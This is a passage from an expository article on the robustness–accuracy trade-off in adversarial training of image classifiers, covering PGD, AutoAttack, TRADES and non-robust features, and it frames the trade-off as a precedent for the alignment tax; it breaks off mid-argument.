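# The robustness–accuracy trade-off in adversarial training as a precedent for the costs of AI alignment

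## Adversarial training and the two accuracies it affects

In adversarial training, developers make an image classifier harder to fool by training it on images that an attack has altered to cause mistakes. The classifier usually becomes worse at labeling ordinary images as a result, which researchers call the robustness–accuracy trade-off. As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public benchmark of attack-resistant classifiers, lists a network trained in the ordinary way that labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker may change each image a little. The adversarially trained network from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) scores 87.14% on unaltered images and 44.04% under attack.

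CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each photograph is 32 pixels square and has three colour values per pixel, so a computer represents it as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3% of its range, a limit written as 8/255.

Mądry's network has 34 layers and the ordinary one has 28, but this difference does not explain the gap in accuracy. Mądry and colleagues reported 95.2% for their own wide network when they trained it on unaltered images and 87.3% after adversarial training.

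### Budgets and the two accuracies

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a change people can hardly perceive can make a deep network misclassify a picture. They found such changes by searching for the ones that most increased the network's prediction error.

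The perturbation budget ε sets how large a "slight" change can be. Write δ for the list of changes to the 3,072 values. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest single change, so an ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, and the attacker can change all of them by the full amount at once. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so under an ℓ2 budget, a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others. RobustBench sets the ℓ2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker could use all of that to move one value by half its range, or to move every value by about 2.3 steps out of 255. Scores under the two budgets are therefore not comparable.

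The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much and with what knowledge of the network. The benchmark *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) gives the attacker complete knowledge of the network. It takes its budgets from earlier work, which chose them to be small enough that the true label should stay the same.

Standard accuracy, or clean accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. The attacker can also leave an image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. Any loss of standard accuracy therefore lowers the maximum robust accuracy the model can reach.

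### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that average. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

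Here x is an image, y is its label, and 𝒟 is the distribution both are drawn from. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted change to the image that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the trainer's search for weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one small move:

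$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

With ε = 8, a colour value of 120 in the original photograph can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 125, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It uses only the gradient's sign. If the sign is positive, raising the value raises the loss, so the attack adds the step size α, which Mądry and colleagues set at 2, and the value reaches 127. A second step in the same direction would take it to 129, which is outside the budget, so the projection Π brings it back to 128. The attack updates all 3,072 values in this way at the same time.

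The attack stops after seven such steps, during which the weights stay fixed. One ordinary gradient-descent step then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image with its original label, and training moves on to the next batch. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still gives this objective and this update as the common formulation.

The inner problem has many local maxima, so PGD could get stuck in a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The attack ended in many different places, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers. This is good evidence that another gradient-following attack would not do much better. However, the restarts could have missed rare, isolated maxima with higher loss, and on some networks the gradients may not guide an attack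 to strong adversarial examples.

### Why AutoAttack replaced the authors' own tests

Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The attack may miss adversarial examples that exist, so the measured figure is an upper bound, and a weak or badly tuned attack makes a defence look strong. For a long time, the people who proposed a defence were mostly the ones who chose and tuned the attack used to test it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. Adversarial examples still existed for these defences, and better attacks found them.

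Measured robust accuracy can be too high even when nobody has cheated. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and when a network is extremely confident, that gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it can make the attack fail for this reason. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a CIFAR-10 network that still classified 79.67% of images correctly under a cross-entropy attack, but only 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

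AutoAttack is a set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that stays the same when all the network's output scores are multiplied by the same positive number. FAB looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label. Square Attack searches at random and uses only the output scores, so hiding the gradient does not help against it. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. The settings are the same for every network, so the developers of a defence have nothing to tune.

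Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in 48 cases, often by more than ten points. In the remaining case, their result was within 0.03 points of the published one. The robust accuracy of Mądry's network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, but others fell much further. AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 26.93% for a 2019 network with a standard accuracy of 92.82%. The reported robust accuracy was 66.9%, which would have made the network much better than Mądry's on both measures. Readers who trusted that figure could have concluded in 2019 that the trade-off had more or less disappeared.

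RobustBench runs AutoAttack independently of the people who submit a model, and it also accepts stronger attacks from outsiders, which are sometimes needed. One entry's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when evaluators added adversarial examples made on a different network. The robust accuracies on the leaderboard are therefore still upper bounds, though much tighter than before.

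### Lost accuracy, extra computation, extra data

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three drawbacks of adversarial training that discussions of "the price of robustness" tend to conflate. Training takes longer, it may need more data, and even with the extra time and data, the resulting model may be less accurate on ordinary inputs. The loss of standard accuracy is the main subject here, but the history of the other two is also worth knowing.

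Adversarial training with PGD takes more computation because each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network. Training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train, while one trained with seven-step PGD took 5,418. Their method, which reuses the gradient from each weight update to change the pixels as well, took 785 minutes. The resulting network was about as robust as the seven-step version (46.82% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.84%), and its standard accuracy was about a point lower.

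A year later, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, revisited a one-step attack that most researchers had dismissed. Training with the attack started from the unaltered image, as in earlier work, produced a network with 0.00% robust accuracy against PGD, while starting it from a random point within the budget raised this to 44.01%. Standard accuracy was about 85% either way. Combined with general techniques for fast training, the random start made it possible to train a network with 45% robust accuracy in six minutes. Much of the speedup came from the general techniques, since they also cut a seven-step run to 69 minutes. One-step training still takes about twice as much computation per pass through the data as ordinary training, but most of the computation originally added by adversarial training proved avoidable.

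*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that robustness can require more data than standard accuracy does. It studies two classes of points, each a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, with the overlap set so that one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% standard error. Learning a classifier that resists ℓ∞ changes of size ε takes on the order of ε²√d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and this lower bound holds for every learning algorithm. If ε is below a small constant and there are enough examples, averaging them yields a classifier with at most 1% robust error. Its standard error cannot be higher than its robust error, so in this model robustness requires more data but no loss of standard accuracy beyond the same 1% limit.

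### The alignment tax, and two kinds of cost

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is what developers lose in capability, money or time by building an AI system that behaves as intended (an aligned system) instead of an unaligned one. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* sorts these losses into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) measures the performance tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. The same subtraction gives a classifier's loss of standard accuracy.

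Whether such a tax is permanent matters because, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out, developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that reduce performance only slightly. The literature disagrees on this question. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the safety tax to the adversarial training of image classifiers and defines it as an inevitable loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. Researchers who study image classifiers have had the same disagreement, and they have about a decade of measurements. For much of that time they kept the dataset and the budget fixed while the methods changed, so we can check which predictions held up.

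The argument depends on distinguishing inherent costs from contingent ones. A cost is inherent if no model could avoid it on the task in question, and contingent if it comes from the data, models or methods people have at present. The exact definition compares two rules for labelling images. The first is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible standard error. The second has the highest standard accuracy of all possible rules that reach a given robust accuracy, including rules nobody knows how to train. If the second rule does worse on clean images than the first, the shortfall is inherent. Any further loss in a real network is contingent. A contingent cost can still be large and last for years, for instance if the missing data is hard to get.

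The answer depends on the budget as well as the images. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change every value by more than half its range can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes, no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 10%. At a budget of 8/255, the answer is much less clear. Tsipras and colleagues built a simple artificial task in which high standard accuracy depends on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. In that task, the loss of accuracy is inherent in the data, and they suggested that the same might be true of real images.

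Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, blaming the trade-off on current training methods. They found that any two images from different classes in CIFAR-10's training set differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker can change each value by at most 0.031, too little to make two such images identical even if both are altered. There must therefore be a rule that labels all of these images correctly, altered or not. However, their measurement covers only the images in the dataset, not every photograph that could have been included.

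A gap between two leaderboard scores could reflect an inherent loss of accuracy or a contingent one. Showing that a loss is inherent requires a proof about all possible classifiers on a stated distribution, and nobody can write down the distribution of photographs. A single better network is enough to show that some of the loss was contingent. RobustBench's top entry has 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, and its standard accuracy closes most of the gap between Mądry's 87.14% and the ordinary network's 94.78%. But it is also a far larger network, trained with 300 million synthetic images, and an ordinary network with the same advantages might well score above 94.78%.

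## Controlled comparisons of standard and adversarial training

To measure how adversarial training affects standard accuracy, researchers train the same network twice on the same images, once with an attack in the training loop and once without. The first researchers to do this expected adversarial training to improve standard accuracy, and on their test problem it did.

### Adversarial examples as extra training data

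The test problem was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues attacked it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) with the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. This attack takes a single step, moving every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$$

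"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (Goodfellow et al., 2014) reports that adversarial training improved both accuracy and robustness on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Training a network on a mixture of original digits and versions altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) reduced its error rate on unaltered test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes in 10,000. A larger network overfitted without adversarial training and had an error rate of 1.14%. With adversarial training, four out of five runs ended at 0.77% and the fifth at 0.83%. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

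Others soon got similar results. *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* (Nøkland, 2015) cut the MNIST error of one simple network from 1.60% to 0.95% and of another from 1.40% to 0.78%. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) used a method closely related to FGSM that limits the ℓ2 norm of the change to the input, and reduced the error of a network like Goodfellow's from 0.94% to 0.78%.

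A natural explanation for these gains was that adversarial training is a form of data augmentation. Developers routinely enlarge a training set with cropped or mirrored copies of its photographs, which keep the same labels, so that the network learns to ignore those changes. An adversarial perturbation also leaves the true label unchanged, and it is the change the network handles worst, so it should be the most useful one to train on. If this explanation were complete, a robust network would be at least as accurate as an ordinary one, and the only drawback would be the extra computing time.

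### Losses on photographs, and the effect of network size

The gains did not carry over to photographs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Tsipras and colleagues list this study among the first to report a drop in standard accuracy.

The ImageNet experiments also exposed a flaw in one-step attacks. A network that Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with FGSM classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly but 86.2% to 88.7% of attacked ones, although an attack should not make images easier to classify. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the resulting pixel changes depend on the label so simply that the network can learn to infer the label from them. The researchers called this label leaking. It disappeared when they used an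 attack that did not need the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on unaltered images and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. Good scores against FGSM, including the early MNIST scores, are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Mądry and colleagues ran the best-controlled of the early comparisons. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks in three ways each. The networks differed only in width, with one having ten times as many channels per layer in its main blocks. The adversarial perturbation budget was 8/255.

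| Training | Network | Unaltered images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | narrow | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | narrow | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| On FGSM examples | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | narrow | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| On PGD examples | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Training on FGSM examples lowered standard accuracy by about five percentage points and gave the networks no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples did make them robust, but it lowered standard accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 in the wide one.

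Mądry and colleagues explain the effect of network size geometrically. A robust classifier's boundary must separate the small boxes of permitted changes around the data points, rather than only the points themselves. This boundary may have to bend much more than an ordinary classifier's, so a small network may be unable to represent it. On MNIST, their smallest networks assigned every image to the same class under PGD training, even though ordinary training could make them accurate.

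The narrow CIFAR-10 network shows a milder form of this problem. At the end of training, its average loss on the adversarial examples it trained on was 1.11, compared with 0.0218 for the wide network. The wide network fitted its adversarial training images almost perfectly, yet its accuracy on new, unaltered images still fell by 7.9 points. Limited capacity to fit the training set can explain much of the narrow network's drop in accuracy, but not the drop that remained in the wide network.

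### The budget and the number of training images

Tsipras and colleagues varied only the perturbation budget. Their CIFAR-10 network had 92.20% standard accuracy after ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered this to 89.64% at a budget of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 did not reduce standard accuracy (99.36%, against 99.31% for ordinary training), but a budget of 0.3 reduced it to 97.37%.

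Tsipras and colleagues tested whether these networks did worse on unaltered images because they had never trained on any. They left half of every training batch unaltered, as Kurakin and colleagues had recommended. This mostly traded robust accuracy for standard accuracy. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, standard accuracy rose from 79.57% to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%. At 4/255, standard accuracy rose by 1.7 points and robust accuracy fell by 2.2.

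The same paper largely reconciles these losses with the early gains. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. With few training images, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, clearly on MNIST and less so on the other two. The advantage shrank as they added images, and on the complete datasets the adversarially trained networks had lower standard accuracy than the ordinary ones.

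One plausible explanation is that adversarial training stops a network from relying on faint patterns. Many of these patterns arise by chance in a small sample, so ignoring them improves accuracy. As the sample grows, more of the faint patterns that the network learns predict the label, and ignoring them lowers accuracy.

These curves support the claim that more data makes the trade-off worse, but only within the range tested, which for CIFAR-10 ends at 50,000 training images. An ordinary network may get most of its benefit from those images while a robust one would keep improving with more, in which case the gap would narrow again.

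### TRADES and the price of each extra point

Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it has no setting for how much standard accuracy to give up, apart from the budget itself. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. Their method, TRADES, starts from a simple piece of bookkeeping. A classifier can fail on an image under attack in two ways that never overlap. Either the classifier already gets the unaltered image wrong, or it gets the unaltered image right but a permitted change takes the image across the classifier's decision boundary. The probabilities therefore add up:

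$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error is 100% minus the standard accuracy, and the boundary error is the share of images that are correctly labelled but close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to change the label. On the leaderboard, Mądry's network has a standard accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Its natural error is 12.86% and its boundary error is 43.10%, which add up to a robust error of 55.96%. Most of its failures under attack are on images it labels correctly when there is no attack.

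Zhang and colleagues gave each kind of error its own term in the training objective. Counting errors gives no useful gradient, so they replaced both counts with smooth losses:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here f_θ(x) is the network's output for image x, and β is the weight on robustness (1/λ in the paper). The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second compares the network's outputs on the altered and original images without using the true label, so it rewards only consistent outputs within the budget, which pushes the boundary away from the images. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two-class problems, an objective of this kind limits how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error, and that this limit is tight in the worst case.

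The inner search works much like PGD, except that TRADES adds a little random noise to the image before the first step. Without the noise, the two outputs would be identical, so the second term would be at its minimum, its gradient would be zero, and the attack would never move away from the original image.

The paper illustrates the role of β with an artificial example, a line divided into strips of width ε that are labelled alternately negative and positive. A classifier that follows the strips exactly has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The TRADES objective favours the exact classifier as β approaches zero and the constant one as β grows without limit.

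On CIFAR-10 the effect is less drastic. Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255, and tested it with 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first points of robust accuracy reduce standard accuracy much less than the last ones do. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 increases robust accuracy by 11.2 points and lowers standard accuracy by 1.8. Raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by one point and lowers standard accuracy by 2.1. A single figure for the loss of standard accuracy is therefore not very informative unless it is reported with the level of robustness achieved. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, the same range of β lowered standard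 accuracy by only a quarter of a point, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the task being easier.

In the reported results, TRADES also outperformed Mądry's earlier method. With β = 1, it reached 88.64% standard and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry's network, which had the same design and faced the same attack. If a different loss function improves both accuracies, then some of the accuracy lost with Mądry's method was due to the method. But the gain in standard accuracy is only 1.3 points, and when Zhang and colleagues trained their own network with Mądry's method, it reached 85.49% instead of 87.30%. Two implementations of one method can therefore differ as much as the two methods do. With β = 6, TRADES raised robust accuracy to 56.61%, but standard accuracy fell to 84.92%, compared with 95.29% for ordinary training of the same design.

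When training stops also matters. In standard training, developers can usually continue long after the network has fitted its training images without much harm to test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, even though robust accuracy on the training images is still rising. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four image datasets and under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

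Keeping the network from around its peak robust accuracy on test data was enough for plain PGD training to match the gains of nearly all the more elaborate methods that followed it, including TRADES. Comparing one method's network at its peak with another's at the end of training is therefore unfair, and some of the progress reported between 2017 and 2020 probably came from such comparisons. Robust overfitting, the decline in robust test accuracy after the peak, also fits the finding of Schmidt and colleagues that robustness can require more data, since networks trained on too little data tend to overfit.

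### What the faint patterns are

The faint patterns in these explanations are non-robust features. Tsipras and colleagues looked for them in a model simple enough to inspect, a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε can shift the sum towards the wrong answer by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. So a pixel is worth using only if its correlation with the label is at least about ε, because below that the attacker gains more from the pixel's weight than the classifier does.

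The trained classifiers behaved as this calculation predicts. Ordinary training gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Tsipras and colleagues then tried ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few enough pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added weaker pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell.

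Nobody can sort the patterns in a colour photograph by hand like this. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found a way to use trained networks to do the sorting. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

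$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary inputs but is unreliable when those inputs are adversarially perturbed. Standard training does not discourage a model from using such features, since it only rewards agreement with the label.

#### A dataset with the non-robust features removed

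For their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues wanted a training set that contained only robust features. They built it from CIFAR-10 in four steps:

1. They trained a network adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The numbers in its second-to-last layer are the features that this robust network uses.
2. For each training image, say a photograph of a frog, they recorded those numbers.
3. They took another training image at random, perhaps a truck, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same numbers as the frog.
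4. They labelled the adjusted image "frog" and put it in the new dataset.

Whatever the robust network responds to in the new image comes from the frog. Everything else is left over from the randomly chosen picture, so it has no systematic connection with the label. The control was a second dataset, built in the same way but with an ordinary network in the first step.

They then trained new networks on these datasets by ordinary training, without any attack, and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images:

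| Training data | Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Built with the robust network | ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Built with an ordinary network | ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the first constructed dataset produced a network that resisted almost half of the attacks at the smaller budget. The training procedure was the same as for the ordinary networks, so the robustness must have come from the data. When Ilyas and colleagues tried other attacks and up to 2,500 PGD steps, accuracy never dropped by more than two points.

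Most of the fall from 95.25% to 85.40% seems to come from the imperfect reconstruction process rather than from the loss of non-robust features. The control dataset, built with an ordinary network, kept the features that such a network uses, yet training on it still lowered accuracy by 7.6 points.

#### A dataset in which the labels look wrong

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful on their own. They took an ordinary network and picked one of the ten classes at random for each training image. They ran PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 until the network assigned the image to that class, then changed the label to match. For example, a picture of a dog might still look exactly like a dog, but the network would classify it as a cat and its new label would be "cat". To a person, nearly all the labels in this dataset look wrong.

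A new network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on the original, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing would give 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a network trained the same way reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for one trained on the real data. Only a pattern too faint for people to notice connected the training images with their labels, but it was enough for the network to recognize dogs and cats in unaltered images.

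The attack might have added a small amount of something robust, such as a trace of cat-like shape, and the new network might have learned from that. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a little of the accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues largely ruled out this explanation with a second version of the dataset, in which the wrong class was always the next one in the list. Images that look like one class then all have the same wrong label, so a network that learned from visible shapes would systematically misclassify the test images. The network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the nine ImageNet classes.

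#### How far the explanation reaches

This explains how adversarial training can lower standard accuracy. Ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from non-robust features. Adversarial training makes those features unusable, so accuracy falls unless something else replaces them. Ilyas and colleagues worked this out exactly for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier predicts the class from the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. The inverse matrix gives great weight to directions in which the points vary little, because even a small displacement there is informative. But an attacker can easily produce such a displacement. Robust training still learns the correct means, but it replaces Σ with a blend of Σ and the identity matrix, which reduces the weight on those directions.

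The account does not explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool a network but that another network can't learn anything general from, so they can't consist of useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in a particular set of weights. Removing a blind spot need not reduce accuracy. Nobody knows in advance whether an attack on a given network will exploit useful features or a blind spot.

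Whether robustness must reduce standard accuracy depends on whether the robust features are good enough by themselves, not just on whether non-robust features exist. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a loss is unavoidable in one artificial task, where the robust feature is sometimes wrong. Ilyas and colleagues describe another artificial task in which ordinary training also picks up non-robust features, but a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy exists and adversarial training finds it. The experiments with relabelled images show that non-robust features are sufficient for fairly high accuracy on photographs, but not that they are necessary for the highest accuracy.

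### Normalization, better standard accuracy and better transfer

Some of the accuracy loss on ImageNet came from batch normalization, which many image networks use to rescale their internal signals according to the mean and variance over the current batch of images. After training, the network uses stored averages of these statistics. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that clean and attacked images produce markedly different statistics, so averages over a mixture of the two suit neither.

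The network had 152 layers, and the perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded only if the network chose a specific wrong class, picked at random from the other 999. This is easier to resist than an attack that succeeds with any mistake, so the robust accuracies here are comparable only with each other. Robust accuracy was 20.9% when the network was trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, and 39.2% when it was trained only on attacked images. Training only on attacked images gave a standard accuracy of 62.3%, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training.

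Xie and Yuille then trained on the mixture again, using separate normalization layers for clean and adversarial batches but sharing all other weights. The network reached 79.3% standard accuracy with the clean layers, slightly better than with ordinary training. With the adversarial layers, it reached 64.4% standard accuracy and 38.3% robust accuracy. Nearly 15 points of standard accuracy thus depended on the normalization layers, a small part of the network, and the shared filters that detect edges, textures and shapes were good enough for both clean and adversarial images.

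This suggests that much of the accuracy loss comes from the normalization layers, but it doesn't remove the trade-off, because whoever runs the network must choose a set of layers without knowing whether somebody has tampered with the image. In another test, Xie and Yuille took the network they had trained only on attacked images and retrained just its normalization layers on clean ones. Standard accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. In the reverse test, filters from ordinary training had 0% robust accuracy even after the normalization layers had adapted to attacked images.

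Changing the normalization method produced a gain that is available in practice. Group normalization computes its statistics separately for each image, so clean and attacked images cannot affect each other's normalization. With it, a network trained on a mixture of the two reached 67.5% standard accuracy and 39.0% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy was 5.2 points higher than that of a network trained with batch normalization on attacked images only, and its robustness was almost the same. Depth also helped under adversarial training. A 638-layer network reached 68.7% standard accuracy, 6.1 points above the 152-layer one, while ordinary training gained very little from depth beyond 200 layers. This agrees with what Mądry and colleagues had found about width.

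Separate normalization also revived the original idea of using adversarial examples as extra training data. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which trains a network with separate normalization layers for clean and adversarial images, then discards the adversarial layers. The finished network is meant for ordinary images. On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the standard accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, then one of the most accurate networks, by 0.7 points. It also added 6.5 points on a version of ImageNet with noise, blur and similar damage. Adversarial examples can therefore improve standard accuracy on a large set of photographs, provided that the network doesn't also have to withstand attacks at test time.

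A network that scores lower on its original task can also be a better starting point for other tasks. Developers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a smaller dataset, such as one of flowers or aircraft. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared robust and ordinary networks as starting points for twelve such datasets. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet but often more accurate on the new task, again measured on unaltered images. A developer who chose a general-purpose starting point by ImageNet score alone would therefore have picked the worse network for many purposes.

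### The limits of holding everything else fixed

If two networks share their design, data and training schedule and differ only in whether they are trained on adversarial examples, the gap between them shows the effect of adversarial training under those settings. But the settings favored standard training, because researchers had spent years choosing network designs, depths and schedules that suited it. Adversarial training turned out to need wider and deeper networks, a different form of normalization and earlier stopping. The first comparisons lacked these changes, so part of the gap they attributed to robustness itself came from unsuitable settings.

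The gap also doesn't show how much of the loss was avoidable. Mądry's wide network would have lost the same 7.9 points whether the photographs made all of the loss unavoidable or a better method could have prevented all of it.

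## Proofs that some tasks force a loss of accuracy

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so theorists who want to prove that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable have invented small artificial tasks and calculated how accurate a robust classifier can be on them.

### One strong feature and 900 weak ones

The best known of these tasks comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Tsipras and colleagues pick a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and then generate d + 1 numbers from which a classifier must guess it:

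$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

The first number, x₁, is a strong feature that equals the label with probability p. The other d numbers are weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean that is a small distance η from zero, on the label's side. With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, the sign of x₁ gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of any one weak feature gives it only 54%.

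Together, though, the weak features are very informative. Their random errors are independent, so the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033, while its centre is still 0.1 from zero. The average has the wrong sign only if it falls more than three standard deviations from its centre in the direction of zero, which happens 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses the sign of this average as its prediction therefore has a standard accuracy of 99.87%.

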